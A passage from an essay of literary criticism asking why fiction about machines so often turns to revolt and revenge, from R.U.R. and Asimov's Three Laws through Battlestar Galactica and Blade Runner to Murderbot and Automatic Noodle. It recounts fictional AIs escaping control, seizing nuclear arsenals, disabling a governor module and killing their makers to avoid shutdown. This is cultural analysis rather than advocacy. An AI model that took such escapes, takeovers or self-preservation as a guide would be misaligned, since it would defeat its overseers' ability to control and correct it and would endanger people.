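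Colossus is also partly obeying orders. Its builders told it to prevent war, and it does. They assumed they would still be in charge afterwards, but didn't think to include that in its instructions. Domination still seems the better label, because Colossus goes well beyond what it was asked to do and plans to solve every other human problem too.

### *Blade Runner*

The opening text of *Blade Runner* describes replicants, the film's artificial people, as "slave labor" on other planets. WFAE's *4 films that show how humans can fortify* (2026) explains that their manufacturer limits their lives to four years to stop them developing emotions or independence. A group led by Roy Batty kills twenty-three people, steals a shuttle, and comes to Earth, where the law allows police to shoot replicants on sight.

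The replicants come to Earth to get longer lives. Batty finds Eldon Tyrell, whose company made him, and asks for more time. Tyrell explains why each possible treatment would fail, and then Batty crushes his skull. Batty has nothing left to gain from Tyrell by then, so it is hard to call the killing anything but revenge. Later he catches Rick Deckard, the policeman who has been hunting the group, and breaks two of his fingers, one for each replicant Deckard has killed.

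Batty then spares Deckard, who is hanging from the edge of a roof. He tells Deckard that living in fear is "what it is to be a slave", pulls him to safety when he loses his grip, and then dies quietly because his four years are up. Batty had a real grievance, a guilty man at his mercy and nothing to lose. Of the eight works, this one comes closest to the revenge assumption's account of how a slave feels, yet Batty gives up revenge while he still has the power to take it. BFI's *10 great films about artificial intelligence* contrasts the film with *Metropolis* (1927), in which artificial people lack a heart and so will always be evil.

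### The Cylons

*Battlestar Galactica* is the strongest case for assuming that a whole population of machines would want revenge. Humans built the Cylons to make life easier, and one day, according to the opening titles, the Cylons "decided to kill their masters". The war ended in an armistice, and the Cylons left to find a world of their own. If the story had ended there, it would have been about a successful revolt.

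Forty years later the Cylons return and destroy the humans' twelve planets with nuclear weapons. Of billions of people, about fifty thousand survive. Nobody had been trying to enslave the Cylons again, and most people had never seen one. Early on, one of the humanlike Cylons wonders aloud whether his kind might be God's retribution for humanity's many sins. The attack looks like a much larger version of the one in which the harbour cranes flatten the foremen's village after the treaty.

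The writers made this much more complicated over four seasons. Some Cylons describe the attack as something children have to do to their parents to grow up. Others believe God wants them to have babies, which they struggle to do. In a third-season episode, William Adama, who commands the *Galactica*, fears that he provoked the attack by sending a spy plane across the armistice line a year earlier. If he did, the attack was partly defensive, but that hardly explains the bombing of twelve planets.

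Cavil, the Cylon who turns out to have planned the massacre, has a more personal complaint. He is furious with the older Cylons who designed him because they gave him a human body when he wanted to see gamma rays and hear X-rays. By then the humanlike Cylons, who claim to be avenging enslaved machines, have enslaved their own robot soldiers, using devices in the soldiers' heads to limit their thinking.

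The disagreement among the Cylons may matter most for the revenge assumption. Two of them who had lived among humans, and had been in love with them, come to think the attack was a crime and persuade many others. The Cylons then occupy a human settlement and try to live alongside the people there, which goes badly, and eventually the Cylons have a civil war. So even in the most vengeful of the group uprisings, some machines want revenge and others reject it. Some officers likewise refused to carry out the killings in Haiti.

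### Makers who strike first

"The Second Renaissance", a two-part short in the animated collection *The Animatrix*, tells the history behind *The Matrix* and gives humans much of the blame for the war with the machines. A household robot kills its owner and the man who has come to scrap it, and tells a court that it did not want to die. The court has it destroyed. Mobs then smash robots in the streets. The surviving machines leave, found their own country, and become very good at manufacturing. They apply to join the United Nations, but the human governments reject them, blockade them and then bomb them.

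Up to that point, nearly all the machines' violence is defence, but after they win it stops looking that way. Humans have blacked out the sky to deprive them of solar power, so the machines use human bodies as an energy source and keep the people sedated in a simulation. This domination has a practical purpose. But a machine envoy also goes to the United Nations to accept the human surrender, then blows up the building with everyone in it. Nobody gives a reason for the bombing, and the humans aren't much of a threat once they have surrendered.

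The geth in the *Mass Effect* games are a network of simple programs that the quarians, an alien people, built as labourers. When the geth begin to ask whether they have souls, the quarians panic and try to shut all of them down. The geth fight back, kill most of the quarians, and drive the survivors off their home planet, but then let them go. One of the geth later explains that they couldn't calculate what it would mean to wipe out their creators. For the next three centuries, the geth keep to themselves, look after the planet, and work on a vast structure in which all their programs could live together.

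The geth were defending themselves, but their war killed billions of people, most of whom can't have been involved in the shutdown order. That goes far beyond what Locke's argument would justify. Still, the geth could have hunted down the survivors and didn't, which strongly suggests that they weren't seeking revenge.

In the first Mass Effect game, from 2007, the geth are invaders who impale people on spikes. The second game, from 2010, reveals that those geth were a breakaway minority who had left to serve a more powerful machine, while the rest had stayed at home. Anyone coding the series in 2008 would have classified the geth as a hostile robot army, which was accurate for the material released by then.

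### A villain of 2025

The best-known machine villain of the past two years is the Entity in *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (May 2025). It began as an intelligence agency's cyberweapon, escaped control, and is taking over the world's nuclear arsenals one country at a time. It plans to start a nuclear war and survive it in a secure data vault.

The Entity never mentions being wronged by anyone in the film, and it doesn't talk about freedom. Several governments and one human villain want to control it, so it has some reason to defend itself, but killing nearly everyone suggests a motive closer to domination. Stat Significant complains that the Entity had "a master plan—but that's about all it had". This is a fair criticism of the film, and it also describes the Skynet of 1984 fairly well. Neither machine has a grievance, which suggests that blockbusters can still portray a machine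 apocalypse without revenge.

*Companion*, released four months earlier, is about a machine with plenty to avenge. Iris is a robot girlfriend who doesn't know she is a robot, and her owner has altered her settings so that she can kill a man for his money. She kills the man when he assaults her. After her owner tries to destroy her, she kills him too, in a fight that a viewer could see as self-defence, revenge or both. She then drives away with the money.

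## Why do storytellers keep choosing revenge?

Writers can make a machine threaten the world without giving it a grievance, as they did with Skynet, Colossus and the Entity. Yet they keep returning to machines that take revenge for being wronged, and critics have offered at least five explanations. Three trace the plot to a fear, one of slaves, one of workers and one of God. The other two are that a wronged enemy makes a plot easier to write and that people tend to attribute human feelings to machines. Most of these explanations account better for a machine's revolt than for its desire for revenge.

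### Fear and guilt about slavery

Bailey is not surprised that Americans embraced stories of robot revolt, since their country has a history of colonialism and slavery and treats freedom as sacred. In *Uncanny Valets*, the historian of science Amanda Rees also connects Western unease about robots with "the mutilating legacy of slavery".

On this account, people in a slave-owning society imagine what they would want in the slave's place and attribute those desires to machines. Fear explains why the machines are strong and numerous, while their grievance comes from guilt, because only someone who suspects that servitude is wrong would expect a servant to have anything to avenge. Of the three fears, this one leads most directly to revenge.

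If the explanation is right, the plot should be strongest in societies that owned slaves. "The Bell-Tower", an American story of 1855, fits this pattern, and its first printing compared machines with resentful slaves. *R.U.R.* did more than any other work to spread the plot, but it is a poor fit. Čapek's country had known serfdom, but it had no plantations and no population of former slaves for his audience to fear. The explanation could account for the play if it covered all forced labour, but it would then apply to most of the world and could no longer explain why Americans in particular took to the plot.

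Guilt is also hard to find in American advertising. *Why Do Robots Rebel?*, by the labour historian Tobias Higbie (2012), describes a 1926 General Electric advertisement headlined "Slaves", with a drawing of a dark-skinned man under a heavy load. The company told readers that electric motors were America's slaves. Higbie remarks that this encouraged readers to see themselves as slave owners, and the company evidently expected them to like the idea.

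Bailey writes that the New York premiere of *R.U.R.* gave the robots silver skin, which would suggest that Americans had turned them into a race. But Higbie describes the robots in that production with black trousers, grey tops and angular haircuts, and doesn't mention silver skin. According to Higbie, the riveted, metallic look came with a later New York production, in 1929.

### Fear of workers' revolution

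Higbie's own explanation is about class. *R.U.R.* reached the stage during a worldwide wave of strikes, a few years after the Bolshevik Revolution, and its robots were plainly workers. Audiences could see in them a rebellion they feared or hoped for. Čapek had something like this in mind. In a letter to the actress he later married, he worried that someone might lead "the ignorant mass man against the world and God".

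If the plot is about class, people should disagree about it along class lines, and Higbie found that reviewers did. John Corbin of *The New York Times* linked the play to a bestseller by Lothrop Stoddard, who blamed revolutions on inferior people's hatred of their superiors. A *Times* reader took it as a warning against giving workers libraries and community houses. The labour press mostly sided with the robots. Rosa Knuuti, writing for the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, explained that the "people" whom the robots kill are the ruling class. The electrical workers' journal cheerfully reported that the robots had formed a union and taken over the world. Red Wedge, a socialist magazine, says that working-class audiences tended to identify with the robots. That may be true, but Higbie's evidence comes from journalists and union officials, who may not have spoken for working-class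 theatregoers.

Fear of workers explains the uprising plot much less well after about 1930. By then cartoonists and advertisers were drawing robots as metal machines, and people worried that robots would take workers' jobs. In the 1950s, according to the S-USIH review of Abnet's book, the sociologist C. Wright Mills used "cheerful robots" to mean passive citizens, who are unlikely to revolt. The plot spread even as robots stopped looking like workers, when it should have faded if fear of workers had been keeping it alive.

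Mudede notices that films about robot revolts rarely show the machines people have most reason to fear, the ones that cut wages and replace staff. In *The Creator* (2023), the robots come from domestic service and fight military machines. He names as the exception *Sleep Dealer* (2008), in which Mexican workers operate robots in the United States by remote control. Higbie makes a similar point about *Battlestar Galactica*, where the Cylons look sleek and corporate and the humans are the working-class heroes.

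### Punishment for making life

The religious explanation is that only God may create a living soul, so anyone who makes one is trespassing and deserves to be destroyed by it. An essay from Aberystwyth University interprets *Frankenstein* this way, as another version of the Faust legend, in which a scholar sells his soul to the devil for knowledge. It quotes Mary Shelley's remark that any human attempt to "mock the stupendous mechanism" of the world's creator would have a frightful effect.

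If this explanation is right, the maker in these stories should suffer even if he treated his creation well. Melville's proud Bannadonna fits the pattern, and so do some later works. Mudede discusses "(Computer Age) Push the Button", a 1984 track by the Brooklyn group Newcleus, in which household machines come for their owners' souls. The singers reflect that people must now think they are gods, and that the Lord can't be pleased.

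*Frankenstein* fits the religious explanation less well than its reputation suggests. The creature complains that Victor abandoned it, and Rees reads the novel as being about a man who failed to care for his offspring. The larger problem is that divine punishment doesn't require the creature to hold a grudge, since a laboratory accident would punish Victor for his pride just as well. The religious explanation therefore accounts for the maker's doom without explaining the machine's motive.

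Isaac Asimov, who called the fear of made beings the Frankenstein complex, didn't think religion fully explained it. In a passage from 1981 quoted by Aberystwyth University, he argued that a machine becomes frightening "in exact proportion" as people lose control of it, and that a fear of being replaced lies behind this. People could have either fear even if no one had wronged the machine.

### Asimov's complaint and the Three Laws

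Asimov began reading science fiction in the 1930s and soon got bored with one of its stock plots. In the introduction to his collection *The Rest of the Robots*, which the University of Michigan quotes, he summed up the plot by writing "robots were created and destroyed their creator" three times in a row. He also resented the "purely faustian interpretation of science", in which knowledge brings ruin.

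He was exaggerating a little. *Tik-Tok and the Three Laws of Robotics* (Abrahm and Kenter, 1978) points to the faithful clockwork man in L. Frank Baum's Oz books, who appeared decades before Asimov's robots. A magazine series about a sympathetic robot named Adam Link began in 1939 with a story called "I, Robot". According to Robohub's *The original "I, Robot" had a Frankenstein complex* (2022), Asimov's publisher reused the title against Asimov's wishes.

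Asimov's answer was to treat a robot like any other piece of technology, which engineers would naturally fit with safeguards. The science fiction writer Greg Bear recounts that John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*, presented the rules to Asimov in a conversation in December 1940. They first appeared together in "Runaround", in March 1942. In paraphrase, the Three Laws of Robotics are:

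1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. It must protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Each law gives way to the ones above it. Other writers soon adopted the idea of the Laws. Roger Clarke reports that within two years Lester del Rey was writing about "built-in unquestioning obedience", and that many authors later took the Laws for granted without quoting them.

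The Laws stop a robot from acting on a grudge, but they don't explain why it would lack one. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), engineers build a few robots without the First Law's clause about inaction. A man angrily tells one of them to lose itself, and it obeys by hiding among identical robots. *Robots, Slaves, and the Paradox of the Human Condition* (Blum, 2016) recounts how the robot psychologist Susan Calvin explains that such robots think humans are inferior, and that this one needs to prove its superiority after the man called it names. Asimov rejected the plot, but his own expert on robots expects them to resent insults from their masters.

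### Are the Laws a code for slaves?

Blum compares the Three Laws to slave laws because both kept servants subordinate so that the system could keep working. The Third Law requires a robot to protect itself, but this ranks below obedience. A robot must therefore destroy itself if anyone orders it to, a condition Rees calls "eternal serfdom".

Asimov invited the comparison between robots and slaves. In "Runaround", the makers of early robots gave them "healthy slave complexes" to reassure a nervous public, and a robot answers questions with "Yes, Master". In "Robot Dreams" (1986), a robot called Elvex dreams of a world where self-protection is the only law and where a man says "Let my people go!" When Calvin presses him, he says that he was the man, and she destroys him at once. Elvex has harmed nobody, and in the dream he asks for freedom, not revenge.

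Slave codes threatened people with punishment because those people wanted to do something other than serve. A robot with no such wish, such as Petersen's contented laundry robot, would have nothing for a code to suppress. The criticism therefore works well against Asimov's fictional robots, some of which clearly want something else, but it doesn't show that every machine with built-in limits is a slave.

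### The needs of the plot

After Asimov gave up the rebellious robot, he needed another source of conflict. He wrote that the Three Laws were just ambiguous enough to supply it, and that to his relief he could always find a new angle in their sixty-one words. This is good evidence that writers choose the uprising because it is useful. A story needs an opponent with a reason to fight, and a mistreated servant has a reason that the writer hardly has to explain, because everyone in the audience has felt wronged.

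If storytellers choose the revenge plot because it is useful, it should outlast the politics of any one period, and it has. Paula Murphy's RTÉ article *Why do so many films show AI going rogue* traces it from *The Invisible Boy* (1957), in which an inventor announces "the revolt of the machine", to Netflix's *Atlas* (2024), in which an AI called Harlan frees other AIs and starts an uprising that causes three million casualties. Those films were made during very different arguments about slavery, labour and religion.

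But this explanation also accounts for revolt better than it accounts for revenge. A writer who needs a fight can get one from a machine that fears being switched off or takes its orders too literally. Revenge might be most useful when a machine has to confront someone face to face and explain itself, as Roy Batty does with Tyrell, though this can't be a general rule, since HAL and Colossus explain themselves at length and neither claims to have been wronged.

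### Human feelings

An Aberystwyth University essay surveys older legends, such as the golem of Prague and the sorcerer's apprentice, in which the made thing has no will of its own and human error causes the harm. Later writers made machines conscious, and these machines could be malevolent, either because people had exploited them or because they wanted power. The essay treats talk of HAL's neurosis as anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to nonhuman things. It quotes the philosopher Edward Ballard, who wrote in 1978 that believing a complicated enough machine would actually become human requires "an irrational leap".

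Ballard was probably too confident about what machines can't be. Yudkowsky's narrower objection, about the punch on the nose, is enough to show that a writer who gives a machine the urge to hit back has made a choice, perhaps without noticing.

The theatre may have encouraged storytellers to choose revenge. Human actors played the robots of *R.U.R.*, so audiences saw human faces and heard human voices. When robots in popular stories became metal machines, writers could keep giving them the motives that had suited those actors.

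Storytellers have to imagine a machine as able to resent before it can take revenge, but anthropomorphism alone doesn't explain why they choose revenge. The same writer could make a machine grateful, bored or in love. If anthropomorphism were the explanation, the machines that most resemble people would be the most vengeful. The replicants and the humanlike Cylons fit this, but AM, the most vengeful of all, has no body.

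### Is Japan different?

In *Imagining New Futures*, Brødsgaard (2025) writes that both popular and academic works contrast a Japan that has a natural affinity for robots with an English-speaking world that fears them. Rees gives the usual reasons. In Shinto and Buddhist traditions an animal or a place can have a spirit, so a machine with one is less of a threat to human status. Japanese employers have also tended to retrain workers whom robots replaced. A master of traditional Japanese automata made the same point about jobs to Bailey.

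Comparing Japan with the United States is a flawed test for two reasons. The countries differ in religion, employment and history of slavery, so friendlier robots in Japanese fiction would support all three explanations for the fear without showing which is right. Japanese robot fiction also didn't develop independently. According to New Savanna (2023), *R.U.R.* played in Tokyo in 1924, and Osamu Tezuka read it as a boy in 1938, thirteen years before he created Astro Boy, the most famous robot in Japanese comics.

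Tezuka's robot stories are only partly friendly. In the 1963 television series, a scientist has Astro built to replace his dead son, then sells the robot to a circus because he doesn't grow, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Astro Boy*. EBSCO's *Astro Boy* describes "Mad Machine", a story about giving robots a day off, as an allegory of slavery and workers' rights.

"The Blue Knight", from 1965, depicts an outright uprising, in which an armoured robot on horseback begins a crusade against people who mistreat robots. The Slings and Arrows' *Astro Boy Volume 19* explains that the story's Robot Laws protect humans but make slaves of robots, so Tezuka's adventure comic also criticised Asimov-style laws. The knight kills cruel overseers and any robots who fight for them. Humans respond by sending thousands of robots to camps for destruction. Astro refuses to join the knight until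 his own family is taken, and then fights beside him. According to the fan site Astro Boy Online's *Volume 19*, the knight's helmet hides the face of a robot boy who had punched a human classmate who hit him first.

The knight is retaliating, though mainly against people who have done something cruel, and Astro is defending his family. Tezuka recalled being pressured in 1965 to make Astro angrier, to suit the mood of the times. He reluctantly did so in the next story, and readers disliked it as much as he did. In this case, somebody's idea of what would sell seems to have mattered more than Japanese religion or the readers' own taste.

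One series can't represent a country's fiction. But the Japanese films on Maynard's list were dystopian more often than the American ones, which makes it harder to believe that the Japanese tradition is generally optimistic.

Recent scholars also doubt the contrast. Cave and Dihal (2023) collected studies in *Imagining AI* of how different regions picture intelligent machines, partly to reduce Hollywood's influence on the subject. Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White wrote its chapter on Japanese robots "with heart". Gray (2026) summarises their research as showing that Japanese engineers' emphasis on heart over cognition is partly a political way of marking Japan as different, and adds that the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson has challenged the image of a "robot-loving" nation. Šabanović (2014) interviewed and observed Japanese roboticists and found that they appeal to culture to justify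 their work and win public acceptance for it. These studies are about engineers more than novelists or comic artists, but they suggest that part of Japan's reputation for loving robots comes from people promoting them.

### Siding with the machines

Explanations based on fear assume that audiences see themselves as the masters, but the labour reviewers of *R.U.R.* cheered for the robots. Mudede finds a more extreme welcome for the machines in Cybotron's song "Clear", where they erase everything human.

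He places the song in Detroit after the car industry had moved much of its work elsewhere, when the prosperity once promised to black workers looked like an illusion. In his reading, the machines erase that broken promise along with the memory of slavery. He insists that they delete the past rather than forget it, because a person who has forgotten something can still know that it is missing. The song's few words don't mention slavery, so this is his interpretation. If he is right, the machines in the most enthusiastic version of the uprising have no motive for revenge, because they have deleted the wrongs they might have avenged.

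Mudede thinks that Hollywood's rebels have lost the past in a less liberating way. He compares Roy Batty's dying speech, which mourns his lost memories, with a scene in Voltaire's *Candide* where a mutilated slave tells two travellers that his injuries are the price of their sugar. Mudede says that films leave out the political root of robot revolts. This is too sweeping, since the opening text of *Blade Runner* calls its replicants slaves. The Stranger also points out that a robot rebel in *The Creator* teaches younger robots that they are slaves fighting for freedom.

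A plot that frightens owners and pleases servants can sell tickets to both. This supports the storytelling explanation and also makes a story's popularity poor evidence of what its audience fears.

### Telling the explanations apart

All five explanations can be true, because they answer somewhat different questions. Giving machines human feelings makes revenge possible. The needs of the plot best explain why the uprising story has lasted a century and spread to so many countries. Slavery, labour and religion explain what particular audiences saw in it, and guilt about slavery probably best explains why the machine so often has a grievance. Religion explains revenge least well, because the religious account works equally well if the machine has no motive.

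None of the existing film counts sorts stories by the machines' motives, and testing these explanations would require doing that for a large sample. If guilt about slavery matters most, revenge, and not just revolt, should be more common in American stories than in those from countries without that history. If fear of workers matters most, uprising stories should cluster around periods of labour unrest, and the uprisings should begin in factories. Under a religious explanation, some makers should die even though they treated their creations well. If the storytelling explanation is right, human and alien villains should seek revenge about as often as machines do. Drafts and editors' letters would also help, because they could show whether a writer began with the grievance or added it after someone asked why the machine was angry.

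## What do freed machines do in stories without revenge?

Some writers agree that keeping a thinking machine as a servant would be wrong, and they free the machine in their stories without having it take revenge. They have to drop at least one of the five claims behind a revenge story, and they don't all drop the same one.

Some novelists wrote these stories in reaction to the usual revenge plot. In a 2024 lecture, which Liptak quotes in *Machine revolt*, the novelist Martha Wells complained that many stories since *R.U.R.* treat it as acceptable to create a sentient being just to serve people. She said many of them end with the machine objecting and going on a rampage "which the brave humans have to defeat". According to Freethought Blogs' *You've all read the Murderbot series, I presume?* (2024), she also quoted the novelist Ann Leckie, who calls the AI takeover a slave revolt story that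 casts the slaves as villains.

### Watching television

Wells's Murderbot Diaries, a series of novellas and novels, began in 2017 and reached television in 2025. The narrator is a SecUnit, a security guard made of machine parts and some human tissue, which a company rents out to teams exploring other planets. A governor module inside it punishes it for disobeying and can kill it. In Brookfield Institute's *Surviving the Corporate Galaxy*, Wells says that a SecUnit also can't go more than a hundred metres from its clients. The companies classify it as equipment, which lets them deny that they are enslaving anyone, but Wells calls it slavery.

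This SecUnit has secretly disabled its governor module and privately calls itself Murderbot. In the opening sentence of *All Systems Red* (Wells, 2017), it says it "could have become a mass murderer" but then found it could pick up the entertainment channels on the company's satellites. It has since spent almost 35,000 hours, or about four years, on serials, films, books, plays and music, and considers itself "a terrible failure" as a "heartless killing machine".

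People in Murderbot's world would be surprised too. Wells told Semel, in *Exclusive Interview*, that people there expect any SecUnit with free will to start killing people at once. They fit governor modules because they expect this.

Murderbot keeps working because it has to hide. If the company found out it was free, it would destroy Murderbot's organic parts and cut up the rest for spares. But fear of discovery doesn't explain how well Murderbot does the job. In the first scene, a huge creature bursts out of the ground and seizes a scientist, Bharadwaj. Murderbot drags her out of its mouth, climbs in instead and shoots the creature from the inside. It carries her up the side of a crater while coaxing along her terrified colleague, Volescu. It opens its helmet to show him a human face and asks whether he has children. By then it has lost a fifth of its body mass. Watching the recording later,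 Murderbot can't believe it said all that, and wonders if it has been watching too much media.

In *Martha Wells on writing an anxious, relatable killbot*, Wells explained to Liptak that Murderbot works out over the later books that it likes protecting people. It disliked the company's version of security, which made it something like a prison guard.

The name "Murderbot" refers to a massacre on an earlier contract, in which it killed a number of people while it was still under control. As a review carried by TechYes correctly says, it hacked the module afterward, partly because it didn't want the company's cheap hardware to make it kill again. Liptak's introduction to that interview instead puts the killings shortly after Murderbot freed itself, which is the order a reader of uprising stories would expect. In *Artificial Condition* (Wells, 2018), Murderbot returns to the mine where the massacre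 happened and learns that malware had made the machines there attack.

Wells keeps most of the revenge assumption. Murderbot's servitude was unjust, and Murderbot resents it and has guns built into its arms. But she drops the assumption that the machine blames everybody. Murderbot remembers clients who would have told it to put down a bleeding person and fetch the equipment, but it doesn't resent Mensah, the survey team leader, who objected about ten times to having to rent it. "I wouldn't have wanted me either," it says. Its enemies are mostly companies. According to *Blade Runner, Murderbot, and the Monstrous Machines of Corporate Capitalism* (2023), Wells sets aside *Blade Runner*'s question of whether an artificial person counts as human and looks at how capitalism determines who counts as a person.

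She also drops the claim that a freed machine wants revenge above all. Frankenstein's creature and Roy Batty both seek out their makers, but Wells says in File 770's *Martha Wells Talks About Murderbot Diaries* that Murderbot would be "deeply uninterested in meeting its creator". It can still be very violent, usually in defence of its clients. A review in Strange Horizons points out that the television series gives more attention to how this violence affects the humans around Murderbot, who witness and mourn a killing.

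One of Wells's goals was to imagine what a machine would want, rather than what people think it would want, though she admits in a New Scientist essay that there is no way to know. She wrote the first Murderbot book in 2016, when she was angry and depressed, and she told Liptak that it was easy to imagine a being with endless television choosing to watch it. When Wells makes Murderbot want to be left alone with a serial, she gives a machine a human feeling, just as writers of revenge stories do.

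Murderbot, the freed machine in *All Systems Red*, doesn't want to be human. *Murderbot, an Autistic-Coded Robot Done Right* (2022) criticizes stories in which a nonhuman earns respect by turning out to be much like us, and cites the android Data in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* as an example. At the end of *All Systems Red*, Mensah buys Murderbot's contract and offers it a home where it can live freely. Murderbot is grateful, but it doesn't like other people making its decisions, so it slips away on a cargo ship.

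### Leaving

The robots in Becky Chambers's novella *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2021) all leave together. People on a moon called Panga had built them for factory work, at first to help human workers and later to replace them, until the factories ran all twenty hours of Panga's day with no human workers. Then the robots became conscious, for reasons nobody has discovered, and put down their tools.

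In Chambers's *A Psalm for the Wild-Built*, humans invite the robots to stay as free citizens. Their speaker, Floor-AB #921, thanks people for not keeping the robots by force but declines. The robots want to see "that which has no design—the untouched wilderness", because humans designed everything they know, including their own bodies. Under the Parting Promise, humans will never seek out the robots, but the robots can come back if they choose, as a review in Strange Horizons explains.

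Unlike the quarians in *Mass Effect*, Panga's humans respect their robots' wishes, so the robots have nothing to defend themselves against. Chambers also leaves out resentment as a motive. The robots weren't conscious for most of their time in the factories, and once they became conscious, nobody made them stay.

Becky Chambers's robots still inherit some of the past. Lyz Peel, writing in Strange Horizons in 2026, describes how they could live forever by repairing themselves but choose to wear out, like everything else in the forest. They build new robots from the parts of dead ones. The central compartment of one robot, Splendid Speckled Mosscap, is still stamped "Property of Wescon Textiles, Inc". The parts also carry "remnants", something between memory and instinct. Mosscap has a remnant of chairs, though it has never sat in one. Other remnants carry trauma from the factories, and Mosscap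 dreads the sight of a ruined one. These are the kind of recollections that Jefferson feared, but they don't make Mosscap angry with people.

Chambers's robots have given up the idea that they need to be useful, unlike Čapek's, who went back to work after their victory. Mosscap meets Dex, a monk who can't see why their work no longer satisfies them, and tells them that nothing has a purpose and that it is enough "to exist in the world and marvel at it". Mosscap thinks it would be fine to spend the rest of its days in a cave, watching stalagmites with a friend.

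Chambers has not presented any of this as an answer to the uprising story. She told Maxwell in *Interview With an Author* that she wanted to write "pure comfort for an adult audience" and that she disagreed with the idea that technology and nature are fundamentally at odds.

A critic might object to this comfort, because machines that forgive so easily may flatter the people who made them. Panga's robots thank their former owners and ask for nothing, and two centuries later Mosscap comes back to find out what humans need. Jourdon Anderson, by contrast, asked his former owner for back wages. In Chambers's defence, her humans have done something to deserve this kindness. They let the robots go and, as Los Angeles Review of Books' *Feeling Solarpunk* describes, gave half of their continent back to nature. But humans who behave this well leave the robots little to forgive, so we can't learn much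 from the book about what a badly treated machine would do.

Chambers also skips the hardest years after the robots leave. The story begins centuries later, when the rebuilding is finished and the towns are charming. A critic in Strange Horizons calls the robots' departure "a global labor walkout" that forced people to abandon their factories and reorganise their societies. A world that depended on automatic factories would presumably have run short of many goods.

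Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) shows an AI's departure from the point of view of the person it leaves. Theodore, who is lonely and going through a divorce, buys an AI that calls itself Samantha. She helps him with tasks such as sorting his email, and they fall in love. Late in the film, he asks whether she is talking to anyone else at that moment, and she tells him she is talking to 8,316 others and is in love with 641 of them. Soon afterwards she leaves with the other AIs for somewhere she can't explain to him. She compares their relationship to a book she loves but now reads so slowly that the spaces between the words are almost infinite, and she tells him she can't live in his book any more.

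In Spike Jonze's *Her*, Samantha never complains that a company sold her or that a stranger put her to work on his inbox. Jonze leaves out resentment and gives her something she wants more than Theodore. She is gentle with him, but he still loses her, and his friend Amy loses her own AI friend the same night. The AIs were a popular product and they all leave at once, so many other people must have been hurt too. If Samantha is a person, that hurt doesn't give her customers a right to keep her. But a machine can hurt people badly without any hostility, by leaving them for something it wants more.

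### Running a restaurant

The four robots in Annalee Newitz's novella *Automatic Noodle* (2025) want to stay in San Francisco and keep working, but for themselves. It is 2064, and California has won independence from the United States in a war in which many robots died fighting. The new country has only partly freed the robots whose minds are equal to human ones. They can move around and take jobs, but they can't vote, open a bank account or own a business. In KQED's *Exploited Robots and a Commitment to Community Populate 2060's San Francisco*, Newitz explains that the model for these limits was the way the United States treats immigrants.

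In *Automatic Noodle*, the robots work at a fast-food restaurant that is a front for laundering cryptocurrency. Staybehind is a former soldier, Sweetie has spent her working life fixed to a customer-service kiosk, Cayenne is a soft, octopus-like robot, and Hands is a pair of arms attached to a mixer. When the owners flee, the robots have to pay off their contracts or be sold as chattel, according to Publishers Weekly. They find a legal loophole and open a noodle shop.

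They call it Authentic Noodle, and it does well until people who hate robots post fake reviews, which lower its ratings until customers can no longer find it online. The attackers insultingly call it "Automatic Noodle", a name the robots prefer and keep, according to Leonardo's *Review of Automatic Noodle by Annalee Newitz* (2025). The robots defend themselves mainly by making friends. They invite in other robots and community groups, and they are generous to children who turn up without money, Liptak writes in *Recommended serving size*.

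Newitz deliberately avoided the uprising plot. The novella *Automatic Noodle* instead asks where robots would want to live and how they would cope with traumatic memories. In *Robots are obsessed with 1990s web aesthetics*, Newitz (2025) compares the usual questions, such as whether robots will rise up, take our jobs or obey us, to those white people asked about Black people under Jim Crow segregation. Newitz thinks that if human-equivalent robots appeared in a world like ours, "they would be living in fear". In an interview with Lamar (2025), *In "Automatic Noodle," The Robots Run The Restaurant*, Newitz mentions the thought experiment in which an AI ordered to make paper clips turns everything into them, including people, and jokes that robots might instead be neighbours "coming over to borrow a paper clip".

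Newitz drops the claim that freed robots have power. The four cooks are outnumbered, and the law is against them. The robots still have plenty to resent. Newitz imagines them looking at old human websites as bitterly as people who have to consume their oppressors' culture, and Lamar mentions that other robots in the book are obsessed with revenge. It is hard to tell from the cooks' peaceful behaviour alone how much they have forgiven, as it is with freed people in the American South.

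They also have other wishes, which seem to matter more to them than their weakness does. Staybehind has military training but spends the book decorating the restaurant. Newitz had already written about robot rebellion in "The Blue Fairy's Manifesto" (2020), a story in which a robot visits automated workplaces, unlocks the workers and tries to recruit them. In *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, Walton describes it as a satire about an attempt at organising that mostly fails.

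Walton objects more generally to stories that invite sympathy for machines, comparing them to stories about the feelings of weapons, written by people who live near daily massacres. Walton thinks the AI industry harms people through inequality, surveillance, automated decisions and its use of energy. These harms don't look much like a person with a grudge, so stories about humanlike machines make them harder to see, whether the machines are kindly or murderous.

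That complaint about the genre is fair, but it applies only partly to *Automatic Noodle*. Newitz told KQED that fictional robots are often a metaphor for people who are different from us, and the novella works well as a story about new arrivals. It also gives a large role to a real kind of algorithm. Newitz based the fake-review plot on delivery apps, whose rankings can determine whether a restaurant survives.

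### Staying with people

The machines in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels (1987–2012) could destroy humanity if they wanted to. The Culture is a society of about thirty trillion people, spread across the galaxy, with no money and no laws. AIs called Minds run its starships and artificial habitats. The largest ships carry millions of people but don't need any of them. In *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), Banks describes the status of the humans on board as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

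Banks admits in the same essay that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with us. His Minds stay partly because nobody has wronged them, so the first claim in the chain doesn't apply to them and they have nothing to resent. Machines too simple to be conscious do all the drudgery. To a Mind, the computer that runs a factory is a glorified calculator, no more exploited than an insect that pollinates a fruit tree. Bryson's rule that real engineers shouldn't build persons and then own them would lead to much the same arrangement.

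Banks also explains why the Minds don't try to take over everything. A machine could fill the galaxy with copies of itself, but a Mind would find that mad and boring. Minds enjoy finding things out, and a universe full of copies would have nothing left to discover.

They enjoy this because other AIs designed them to. A few machines turn out differently, and the Culture offers them a choice of redesign, a more limited role or supervised exile. Bales's worry about the willing servant, whose wishes exist because they suit its creators, still applies, because a Mind didn't choose from scratch to like its life. The worry is weaker here, since the designers have nearly always been other AIs and leave each new one a lot of room to develop.

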